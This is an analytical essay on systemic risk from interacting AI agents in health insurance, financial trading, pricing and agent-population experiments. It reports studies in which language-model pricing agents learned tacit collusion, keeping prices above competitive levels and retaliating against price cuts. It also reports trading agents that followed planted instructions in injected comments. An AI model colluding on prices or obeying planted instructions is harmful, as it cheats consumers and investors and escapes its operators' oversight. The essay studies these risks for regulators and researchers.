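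In the survey, 52 of the 76 companies that sold individual plans were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorisation requests for possible approval, and 29 of them had it in production. Only nine were doing so for possible denial, and four of those had it in production. Software that only approves requests can still affect refusals, because it determines which requests go to a person who may refuse them. The companies answered in the winter of 2024–25, and the survey did not cover hospitals, so it can't show how insurers' and hospitals' software responded to each other.

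One side sometimes owns the other. In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, Humphreys (2025) reports that 14 of the insurers selling individual plans owned provider groups and 12 were owned by provider groups.

In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) summarize their January 2026 *Health Affairs* article, "The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review". The Stanford team drew on existing research, a review of vendors' online offerings, and ethics assessments of tools at Stanford Health Care, but did not measure an arms race. They say that concrete evidence of how widely insurers and providers use such tools, and how well the tools work, "remains scarce".

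Mello and colleagues do identify a way for one side's software to learn the other side's habits. Some tools predict which refusals an insurer will reverse on appeal. Suppose an insurer has usually reversed its refusals of knee scans but upheld its refusals of back scans, although both were equally wrong. A tool trained on that record will advise hospitals to appeal the knee cases and drop the back cases. The insurer then faces fewer appeals over back scans, which gives it a reason to keep refusing them. Mello and colleagues warn that tools trained on past decisions can entrench errors in this way, though they don't report having observed it.

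PHTI comes closest to describing the whole system. Its evidence comes from a workshop in January 2026, where leaders from health systems, insurers, technology developers, investment firms and federal agencies spoke on condition of anonymity. Several described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about a single request. PHTI concluded that AI may reduce what each organisation spends on a prior authorisation but has not reduced costs across the system.

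Both parts of that conclusion can be true. PHTI cites estimates that one round of a prior authorisation costs the insurer $40–50 and the provider $20–30, or about $70 in total using the midpoints. If AI halved the cost of each round but increased the number of rounds from one to three, the request would cost $105. This is only an illustration, because PHTI doesn't give the number of rounds before and after AI.

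PHTI reports that one health system gained an average of $1,004 a month per provider after installing an AI scribe, as visits billed at the top two levels of complexity increased by 5% and 7%. The figure comes from a KLAS Research report on the returns from one vendor's product, so it is weak evidence about hospitals in general. The proportion of complex visits had also been rising for a decade, partly because patients were older and sicker.

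Even a reliable figure for extra revenue would not show how much of it was excessive, because that requires knowing F, the correct level of billing. Researchers can set the correct price in a simulated market, but hospitals and insurers disagree about the correct level of billing.

### Adaptation or an old dispute automated

Some evidence supports the first two steps of the loop. Insurers at the PHTI workshop said that coding intensity rose as soon as providers switched on AI tools, and some insurers have responded with algorithms that lower unusually high codes. But much of the later response came from people. Providers objected, state regulators asked questions, and several insurers paused, delayed or withdrew their policies. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict AI-enabled downcoding.

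Steps 3 and 4, in which each side's software changes in response to the other's, have a plausible mechanism, but the survey, the Stanford work and the PHTI report contain no direct evidence of them. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) notes that studies found denials were often reversed before AI, including an 82% overturn rate on appeal in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public programme for older Americans. According to PHTI, only 12% of denials there lead to an appeal, and those may be the strongest cases. The data fit two sides automating an old dispute better than they fit AI systems adapting to each other.

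If the software is adapting, holding one side's model fixed should slow the other's drift. If the organisations are just following their incentives with faster tools, the remedy is to change how insurers pay. Participants in the PHTI workshop generally favoured adjusting prices.

Researchers could compare the notes a hospital submits to insurers that suspended their downcoding policies with those it submits to insurers that kept them. The notes should diverge if the hospital's software is adapting to each insurer, whereas coding should rise equally for both groups if the scribe is merely recording more of every visit. Traditional Medicare has historically not required prior authorisation, but the government is now testing AI-assisted authorisation for a limited set of services, so researchers could also look for changes in documentation once it begins.

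Some evidence about step 4 may already exist. Humphreys reports that 63 insurers said they test their models for drift, meaning a change over time in the data or in the model's performance. These tests could detect a change in how hospitals' software writes notes, but regulators keep individual companies' survey answers confidential.

Much of the exchange between hospitals and insurers is also still manual, which leaves slack between the two sides. PHTI reports that only 40% of prior authorisation transactions are automated, and that most still involve phone calls, faxes or other manual work. A federal rule requires many insurers to offer a direct digital connection by January 2027, which would couple the two sides more tightly, in Perrow's terms.

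### When a connection catches errors

The same connections can prevent mistakes. Optum Rx, which manages drug benefits, used software to handle prior authorisations in a pilot with the Cleveland Clinic. The company reported 68% fewer denials for missing information and 88% fewer appeals, according to PHTI, which cites no independent confirmation. Fewer appeals are an improvement only if patients are getting the treatment they need. Still, a connection ought to prevent denials for missing information, because it links the clinic's patient records to the insurer's rules.

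PHTI gives an example of how this could work during a visit. A doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy, but the guideline supports 12. The system immediately flags the difference, shows that 12 sessions could get immediate approval, and lists what the doctor must submit to support the other six. The doctor can then quickly correct the request instead of waiting for a refusal and appealing it.

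Agent C in the emergency department could make a similar correction if it had its own information about the patient. A nurse's note that a patient's foot is cold and numb is a reason to see him quickly, however A has labeled the fracture. Athni's scenario is dangerous because C relies on A's label, and a hospital could build the chain differently.

There is also some evidence that groups of agents can outperform a single model. Xu and colleagues report that ESCARGOT, a multi-agent system, reached 80–90% accuracy in chronic disease management, against 50% for ChatGPT alone. They caution that most tests of such systems use virtual environments and synthetic or approximated patients. The results show that adding agents need not compound errors, but the agents in a working hospital may come from different suppliers who never tested them together.

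Xie and colleagues recommend testing multi-agent systems in a sandbox, a copy cut off from real patients. A hospital could use one to find out which kind of triage chain it has bought. It could feed in 50 deliberately mislabeled scans and see whether the number that get past the later checks is closer to 8 or 40.

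## Finance: trading and pricing agents that move together

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in just over half an hour. Papers on AI in financial markets cite this "flash crash" as a precedent because software did much of the selling and nobody planned the result. Ross and colleagues, who built their model for markets before applying it to medical billing, put the brief loss at nearly $1 trillion. They cite the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules moving together, but the official inquiry described something closer to a cascade.

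### The flash crash

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The group's software set the pace of selling at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This account comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report published that September by staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length. Fears about Europe's economy had already pushed the Dow Jones index down 2.5% before the crash began, the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported.

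High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and resells very quickly, bought some of the first contracts sold. They don't hold large positions for long, so they soon began trading the contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This "hot potato" trading raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, and the fund's software sold in proportion to volume. If trading rises from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume sells 9,000 a minute instead of 4,500, even when all the extra trades are between the same few firms.

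The E-mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to the extract in Mother Jones (2010). By the end, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. But the selling had already spread to shares, because arbitrageurs were buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

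Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Researchers have since disputed parts of the story. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund never placed orders that could execute immediately. But Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's trades and found that half its orders were market orders, which execute immediately. Another group found abnormal trading patterns hours before the crash.

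The role of high-frequency traders is also contested. The Los Angeles Times reported that some firms' programs left the market altogether. Kirilenko and colleagues examined account-level records of every E-mini trade over four days and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three days before. Both accounts can be true, because the study covers one futures market and describes the traders as a group.

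If Kirilenko and colleagues are right, the crash could happen without these programs behaving unusually, so a test on an ordinary day would have found nothing wrong with them. The programs and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the order was for 75,000.

This makes the flash crash good evidence for cascades in tightly coupled markets, but weaker evidence that many traders will sell together because they think alike, a claim AI scenarios often use it to support. Kohli (2026) describes two closer precedents in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. Before the crash of October 1987, investment managers had $60–90 billion under "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to sell shares as prices fell. In August 2007, funds that traded using statistical models held similar positions and sold them at the same time.

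### Why more traders may not mean more variety

Suppose N trading agents each hold a position that varies with standard deviation σ, and any two positions have correlation ρ. The variance of their total has N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each agent paired with each other agent. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average position:

σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

This is the formula from the billing model, rearranged. Its square root shows how far the average agent's position typically swings:

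| Number of agents | Swing at ρ = 0 | Swing at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.61σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.55σ |
| 1,000 | 0.03σ | 0.55σ |

If each of 100 agents typically swings by $1 million, the market's total typically swings by about $10 million when the agents are independent and about $55 million when each pair has a correlation of about 0.3. Adding agents cannot bring the typical swing of their average below √ρ·σ, where ρ is the correlation between pairs and σ is one agent's typical swing. The average of the 100 correlated agents varies as much as the average of about 3.3 independent ones.

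Model monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one model or a few similar ones, is one possible source of ρ. Agents' actions can also be correlated because they read the same news or follow the same rule for limiting losses. The formula does not distinguish between these causes, although their remedies differ. It also assumes that ρ is fixed, but correlations in markets tend to rise in bad times. In Kohli's data on 20 large American companies, the average correlation between share returns was 0.18 in calm periods and 0.48 in stressed ones. Anyone who measured ρ among trading agents in a quiet month could easily underestimate its value under stress.

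### Do better models trade more alike?

Ross and colleagues tested whether more capable models make more strongly correlated trades. Seven models each traded in 64 invented situations that varied in the recent trend, the volatility, the analysts' views and the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading that this gap explained, then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs.

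Pairs of models that scored higher on general ability tests had more similar remainders. Two models from the same company were no more alike than their abilities would predict, so buying from several providers may achieve less than it seems to. Averaging over the models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.48.

The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so they are not 21 independent pieces of evidence. The strongest model Ross and colleagues list is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the trend may not continue beyond it. A higher correlation doesn't necessarily make a market riskier. The lower limit on the variance is ρσ², and better models may make smaller errors, which would reduce σ². If ρ rose from 0.3 to 0.5 while σ² fell from 1 to 0.5, the limit would fall from 0.30 to 0.25. Ross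 and colleagues acknowledge that both quantities can change, but they measure only correlation in their test of capability.

They then built an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many simulated agents interact and the researcher measures the overall result. Unlike in a real market, a researcher can rerun the same events with one thing changed. The simulated market had a single asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 two-thirds of the way through. Some traders bought and sold at random. Language-model agents, all from one model family in each run, received the price, its recent history and a noisy estimate of the true value. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it.

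As language models replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. Agreement helped because the agents agreed on something roughly correct. In a second experiment, every agent also received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. When the comments were harmless market chatter, it was right every time it traded.

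The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures obedience to planted instructions. It is more like an attack on a shared news feed than a case of agents drifting into a common mistake. Each market contained only one family of models, so these runs can't show whether a mixture would have resisted better. It might not have, because the appendix reports that all the agents began with similar holdings and so ran out of cash or shares at similar times, which would make them trade alike whichever model they ran.

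### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

In a market with one asset, every pessimistic agent sells it. Kohli's simulation has 20 stocks, so agents that dislike one company can sell its shares and buy another's, and the market as a whole may hardly move.

Kohli models wealth-management apps that invest for ordinary clients. The agents in his simulation follow fixed rules and are not language models, but he sets the correlation between their opinions using measurements of real models, including the 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. Each simulated day goes through these steps:

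1. Each agent forms an opinion of every share. The opinion mixes a view common to all AI providers, a view particular to its own provider and something specific to the client.
2. It tilts the client's portfolio slightly towards the shares it likes. It does this only when the client talks to it, which happens more often after a big market move.
3. It checks risk. Half the agents cut their holdings when the market becomes volatile, and 30% halve them once a client has lost more than 15%.
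4. It trades immediately, and the combined trades of all the agents move prices, which feed into the next day's risk checks.

Kohli takes the underlying price movements from 8,312 days of real returns between 1990 and 2022. He measures market-wide selling by how far the agents themselves push prices down over five days, using the size of fall that is exceeded only 1% of the time. That fall was 62 basis points (0.62%) when agents managed 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%.

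The agents' opinions varied so little that, however many clients there were, they were equivalent to those of about two independent investors. That figure assumes the concentration of today's consumer chatbots, where one provider has 80.5% of usage. Splitting the market evenly among countless providers would raise it only to 3.5, because all providers have a view in common. Yet market-wide selling did not increase with concentration. Kohli concludes that a monoculture of models causes crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same shares together, while synchronised risk rules cause the whole market to fall.

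His own tests support the conclusion about risk rules better than the one about crowding. The table shows the effects of three changes, with 95% intervals. "Crowding" is the size of the price moves in individual shares after subtracting the market-wide move.

| Change | Market-wide selling | Crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Spread clients evenly over ten providers | −1% (±8) | −1% (±3) |
| Make advice more personal | +5% (±4) | −10% (±1) |
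| Vary the risk rules, trade over five days and cap trading on heavy days | −64% (±13) | −24% (±5) |

Having ten equal providers also made no detectable difference to crowding. In markets where agents acted more strongly on their opinions, spreading clients over ten providers reduced crowding by 5% (±3), and making advice more personal reduced it by 15% (±5). Similar opinions therefore seem to contribute to crowding, but adding providers helps only a little, perhaps because their models already agree so much.

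The finding on market-wide selling also depends on how Kohli represents opinions. His agents mostly make small tilts between shares and seldom decide together that all shares are a bad investment. When he fed them misinformation that made them more pessimistic, concentration mattered a great deal. An error confined to a provider with 80% of clients lowered the market by 105 basis points, compared with 19 for the same error at a provider with 10%. This fits the result of Ross and colleagues' misinformation test. Using several providers protects against a fault in one of them, but not against a false report that they all read or a shared rule for cutting losses.

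Before diversifying models, as Hammond and colleagues advise when systems behave alike, an analyst has to find out what the systems share. If two banks' agents run on different language models but sell at the same volatility limit, changing one bank's limit will do more to keep them from selling at the same time than changing its model.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 replay, the market's fall from peak to trough was 858 basis points deeper than the actual fall of 39.7%. In the 2008 replay, it was 148 basis points shallower than the actual fall, because agents sold early and bought again before the lowest point. The risk in this model therefore lies mainly in fast crashes. The 2020 figure may be too high because the actual returns already include selling by funds with similar volatility rules, which the replay may partly count twice. Each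 estimate also rests on only three runs. Baseline market-wide selling was 141 basis points in one set of runs and 195 in another, although the baseline appears to be the same. Kohli makes the percentage comparisons between matched runs, so they are more trustworthy than the levels.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

The traders in both simulations move together because they share something, and they need not respond to one another. Tacit collusion does require competitors to respond to one another, because each keeps its prices high expecting the others to punish a price cut.

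Suppose two shops each earn $10 a week at a high price and $6 at a competitive one. A shop that undercuts the other earns $15 for a week. If the rival retaliates with one week of low prices, the shop that undercut earns $21 over two weeks instead of $20, so cheating pays. If the low prices last two weeks, it earns $27 over three weeks instead of $30, so cheating loses money. Afterwards both shops have a reason to return to the high price. The arrangement fails if one shop cares only about this week's earnings or can't see what the other charges.

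Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that simple learning software can discover this strategy, a result recounted in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). The software used Q-learning, which estimates how much each price will earn in each situation and revises the estimate after every sale. Without being told to cooperate, the programs learned after long training to keep prices above the competitive level, punish a price cut with cuts of their own, and ease the punishment over several rounds. Sceptics replied that few businesses would use software that was slow and costly to train and easy for rivals to exploit.

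### What language-model sellers did

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with pretrained language models. Two agents running GPT-4 each set a price for 300 rounds. Each saw all prices from the previous 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Fish and colleagues told the agents to seek the highest long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or retaliation or reveal that the competitor was a machine.

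The researchers compared the results with the competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its price, and the monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' combined profit. They ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The version that repeated the importance of profit produced close to the monopoly profit. The other version, which reminded the agent that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, led to lower prices. A manager could write either version without thinking about collusion.

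Fish and colleagues have evidence that high prices among sellers running the same model are not just correlated behaviour without collusion, in which each agent charges more because the model favours high prices. On average, agents followed their rivals' price cuts and increases, and the effect lasted several rounds. The researchers also rewound runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had before. Concern about price wars can therefore raise prices, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The main results also held for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

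In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such prices persist when the sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 10% |
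| Two agents, one with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A larger model and a smaller one | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and data match the example of the two shops. The fall from 22% to 7% is further evidence of mutual response, because an agent that merely tended to set high prices would have little need to see its rival's. But differences between sellers do not always restore competition. When a larger model faced a smaller one, the larger model led, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed high. Three sellers reached higher prices than two, so the number of sellers is not a reliable guide to competition in small markets.

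Collusion can also take forms other than high prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which firms run by language models divided a market by specialising in different products, without exchanging messages. It also cites work on shopping platforms and sellers that separately learned to exploit the same weaknesses in customers' AI shopping agents. A regulator watching for rivals with matching prices would miss the second case, because the platforms and sellers weren't competitors.

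Trading agents may be able to collude too. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which speculators using Q-learning kept their profits above the competitive level. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, drew attention to this kind of evidence. The harm would be hard to notice, because other investors would get slightly worse prices every day and there would be no crash to investigate.

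### How much depends on the setup

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that these results depend on the setup. It uses a harsher market, in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one takes every customer. Prices in such a market should fall almost to cost, and most conventional learning programs do reach that level, though some take millions of rounds.

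In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, language models' pricing depended on how they were set up. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose one price every round kept prices high. The researchers also tried querying the model only once every 25 rounds, giving it a summary of past results and asking for a set of probabilities over possible prices. Two agents set up this way moved towards the competitive price. If an agent tried a high price and lost profit, it gave high prices less weight next time.

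In a mixed market, one agent set a high price, and the other, which couldn't see that price, learned how far below it to stay to win the customers. The first agent sometimes cut its price for a while to win them back, then returned to its high price. Prices stayed above cost even though the sellers kept undercutting each other, a pattern that fits neither competition nor a stable agreement. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for these results because of its legal meaning.

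The objection is right about any single number, since a 22% increase in a laboratory market doesn't predict a 22% increase in air fares. It is weaker as an argument that the danger is unreal, because sellers choose the setup and will tend to keep one that makes money. They have less reason to use a language model for cheap goods, where asking it to set every price may cost more than it earns. A competition authority that examines only the model and its instructions could miss the most important factors, which are how often the software requests a price and which data it gives the model.

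There is less evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad and others which found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only when all the local competitors used them. This would happen if the algorithms responded to each other's prices, and is hard to explain if they only estimate demand better. Fish and colleagues cite another study in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their mark-ups faster. Either explanation fits that result. Airlines including Delta have begun using generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues say that such uses are too recent to have produced enough public data to be useful.

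### From a warning to a stress scenario

Central banks already use stress tests to study events that have not happened. They specify a shock, such as a steep fall in share prices, and work out who would lose how much. A stress scenario for AI also has to include how the software reacts, since its selling would make the shock larger.

Kohli lists authorities that have identified herding and concentration as ways AI could threaten financial stability, including the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, in 2024 and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee in April 2025. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report from the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee that raises a similar concern: institutions using similar models may come to behave more alike and become harder to supervise. These warnings provide the start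 of a threat model by identifying the shared systems and the kind of harm. To turn a warning into a stress scenario, a supervisor would also need to specify how much money the agents manage, what makes them sell and how far their selling moves prices. Kohli argues that a model connecting these steps to losses has been missing, and he offers one.

His replay of 2020 illustrates such a scenario. It uses the actual sequence of returns as the shock, assumes that agents manage 10% of the market, and produces a trough 858 basis points deeper. A supervisor can then change one assumption at a time. With varied risk rules, slower trading and a cap on heavy days, the extra fall drops to 252 basis points, although the interval (±263) includes no extra fall.

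Other scenarios are still hypothetical. PYMNTS, a trade publication, describes thousands of AI agents that manage companies' cash and react to the same signal by delaying payments, causing gridlock. This would begin as correlated behaviour and become a cascade, since each delayed payment is income another company was counting on. To test this scenario, a central bank would need to know which companies pay one another, how much cash each holds and how long the agents would wait. PYMNTS recommends limits and human checkpoints for the agents, but the checkpoints could also delay payments if thousands of companies reached them on the same morning.

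Supervisors could also look for fragility before a crisis. Kohli proposes an index based on the agents' combined trading, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices. In 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen settings, he calculated the index from the first half of each run and used it to forecast market-wide selling in the second half. The index explained 56% of the variation, while the agents' share of the market explained 23% and the concentration of providers explained none. The same simulator generated both halves, so the test shows that the index works in markets built like his. The index would need to be tested on real trading data before anyone could rely on its forecasts.

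### What finance can and cannot calibrate

Calibrating a simulation means adjusting it until it reproduces real-world measurements, and finance has unusually good ones. Kohli could draw on 33 years of daily prices and on established estimates of how far a large order moves a price. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) calibrates a model of AI traders to the fine detail of high-frequency market data. Kirilenko and colleagues could follow each account's trades second by second through the flash crash. Hospitals and benefits offices may also keep detailed records, but nobody can use those records to replay the same crisis with a thousand different mixtures of software.

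Finance researchers can also measure how large an error is, because a simulated asset has a true value and a simulated shop has a competitive price. Medical billing has no such benchmark, and neither do the agencies in the benefits scenario, because they don't learn which of the people they refused were honest.

Kohli has good data on the market but not on the agents. His simulated market has annual volatility of 19.5%, compared with 18.9% in the real one. This similarity is expected because he builds his price movements out of real returns, and it barely changes when he adds the agents. He acknowledges that data on trading by such agents do not yet exist at scale, and he assumes both their share of the market and the proportion that follows each risk rule. He also leaves out traders who anticipate the agents' selling, who could either cushion the fall or deepen it by selling first.

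Better records would close part of this gap. Kirilenko and colleagues had to infer from trading behavior which accounts belonged to high-frequency traders. If each order carried a label for the model and the risk rule behind it, a regulator could measure the correlation between agents directly, on both calm and bad days, instead of relying on an estimate from 64 invented situations.

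## Experiments with populations of language-model agents, and Moltbook

The sellers in the pricing experiments could profit by responding to each other. It is less obvious that agents would make the same choice when nothing depends on it. To test this, researchers have given populations of language-model agents a meaningless choice and recorded whether they settled on the same option.

### A thousand agents and two letters

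In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia asked groups of up to 1,000 agents to choose between the letters k and z. They used ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, dating from 2023 and 2024. Each group started evenly split between the two letters. At each step, a program picked one agent at random and showed it the letter each other agent currently supported, listed under random names such as "X7v". The prompt referred to the other agents as "all your friends" and instructed the agent to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. It contained no request for agreement and no offer of a reward, and the agent had no memory of earlier steps.

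Agreement alone would not show that the agents influenced one another. If a model favoured the letter k, every agent running it would choose k, and their choices would be correlated without any influence between them. The researchers therefore swapped the two letters at random between steps, so that a preference for k would not consistently favour either side.

In groups of 50, with each agent choosing about ten times, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs. Agents running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

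One formula describes most of the models. Let m be the lead of the first option, as a fraction of the group, so that 30 supporters against 20 gives m = 0.2. The probability that the next agent chooses the first option is approximately

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, which keeps P between 0 and 1. β (beta), which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the larger side. With the group split 60 to 40, the formula gives these results:

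| β | Chance of choosing the option with 60% support | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | It shrinks |
| 1 | 60% | It barely changes |
| 3 | 77% | It grows |

At β = 1, the agent's choice is equivalent to copying one name from the list at random. When β is above 1, a small lead that arises by chance tends to grow.

Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet. Each atom can point only up or down and tends to line up with the average of the others. In a cold magnet most atoms point the same way, but heat disrupts this alignment, and above a certain temperature they point at random and the magnetism disappears. A higher β corresponds to a colder magnet. The shared formula let the researchers use existing results from physics, but it doesn't explain why a language model follows a majority.

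One of those results explains why large groups fail to agree. At β = 2 the lead settles at about 0.96, which leaves about 2% of the agents on the other side at any moment. In a group of 50 that is one agent, and it will soon switch. In a group of 1,000 it is about 20 agents, and unanimity requires all of them to be on the larger side at once. The β that a group of N agents needs for quick agreement is roughly

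β = ½ ln N

or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Meanwhile, most models' β falls as the list of friends gets longer. The critical group size is the point at which a model's β drops below what the group needs. Beyond it, the time to reach agreement grows exponentially, so in practice the group never gets there.

De Marzo and colleagues estimate the critical size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The timing for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. Critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Newer models can therefore probably agree in larger groups, but too few models were tested to estimate how much larger.

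It is unclear why longer lists weaken the majority force, but poor counting can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also showed the models sequences of 501 letters, split fairly evenly between k and z, and asked which letter was more frequent. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow a majority of "friends" even in a group of 20. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) still attributes the limit to perception. It cites evidence that language models represent quantities on a compressed scale, but as motivation for the idea, not proof.

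The results also depend on how the prompt is worded. Of five versions of the prompt, two produced very different behaviour in Llama 3 70B, and one produced a smaller difference in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the University of Konstanz press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo says that every model tested followed the same law, but the preprint reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception and tended to go against small majorities.

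In the terms used for the woman in the hostel, this is mutual adjustment without messages, and nobody asked for it. But the agents had to answer, and they had only the list to base an answer on. The press release and the preprint both compare the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 to 200 people with whom one person can supposedly keep up a relationship. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out that this number is disputed and that people coordinate through relationships and institutions, which these agents lacked. De Marzo told Öz that the study shows a basic ingredient of coordination, not that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

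### Agreement on an option the agents disfavour

Real choices are seldom between k and z. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of meaningful opinions. They added a term, h, for the model's own preference:

P = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

If β is large and h is small, a group can stay on a side its members would otherwise reject. Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly divided, but when 90% of them started on the other side, almost every run stayed there. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups running the same model always ended up favouring renewables, whatever the starting split. The researchers use "collective misalignment" to mean only that a group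 departs from its own usual preference, as in the first example, whichever opinion is better.

The formula also gives the strongest individual preference that a group can override. At β = 2, a group can stay stuck on the less favoured side even if each agent would pick its favourite up to 74% of the time when the group is evenly divided. At β = 3, the limit is 93%. Someone who tested a single agent and saw it choose the expected option nine times out of ten would have little reason to suspect that a group of these agents could hold the opposite position.

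Temporary pressure can have the same effect. On the gender question, 35 agents that never changed their answer moved a group of 50 to the other side, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed the 35. On energy, even 225 such agents produced no lasting change. The 35 agents on the gender question made up 41% of the total of 85, a larger share than the abstract's warning about "small numbers of adversarial agents" suggests.

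### Conventions that form in pairs

In these studies every agent saw the whole group, but Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, let each agent see much less of it. Their experiment, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, is a version of the naming game, a standard way to study how conventions begin.

1. A program picks two of 24 agents at random.
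2. Each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent sees what its partner chose and keeps a record of its last five encounters.

The researchers rewarded agreement within a pair. The prompt did not mention a wider population, so nobody asked the agents to agree on one letter across the group.

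The group still settled on one letter. Pairs seldom matched at first. In a version with only two letters, agents running Llama 3.1 that matched in their first encounter kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that did not match switched 97.3% of the time. Once a letter was ahead, agents that used it matched more often and so kept it. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached consensus.

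Some letters won far more often than luck would explain, partly because some models already preferred certain letters. But the effect also appeared in models with no initial preference. When agents running Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M, 50.8% chose M in their first encounter, close enough to half that chance could explain the difference. By the third encounter, agents chose M 56.3% of the time. This shift came from how the model handled conflicting memories. An agent that had played M and then Q, and had met the opposite letter each time, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. After the same history with the letters swapped, an agent chose Q in only 45.1% of cases. Each extra choice of M then made M more common in other agents' memories.

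The agents were unbiased only in their first choices, although this result is often described as bias arising from unbiased agents. A single model already showed the bias when responding to a particular history, so a tester could have found it by supplying that history, without running a group.

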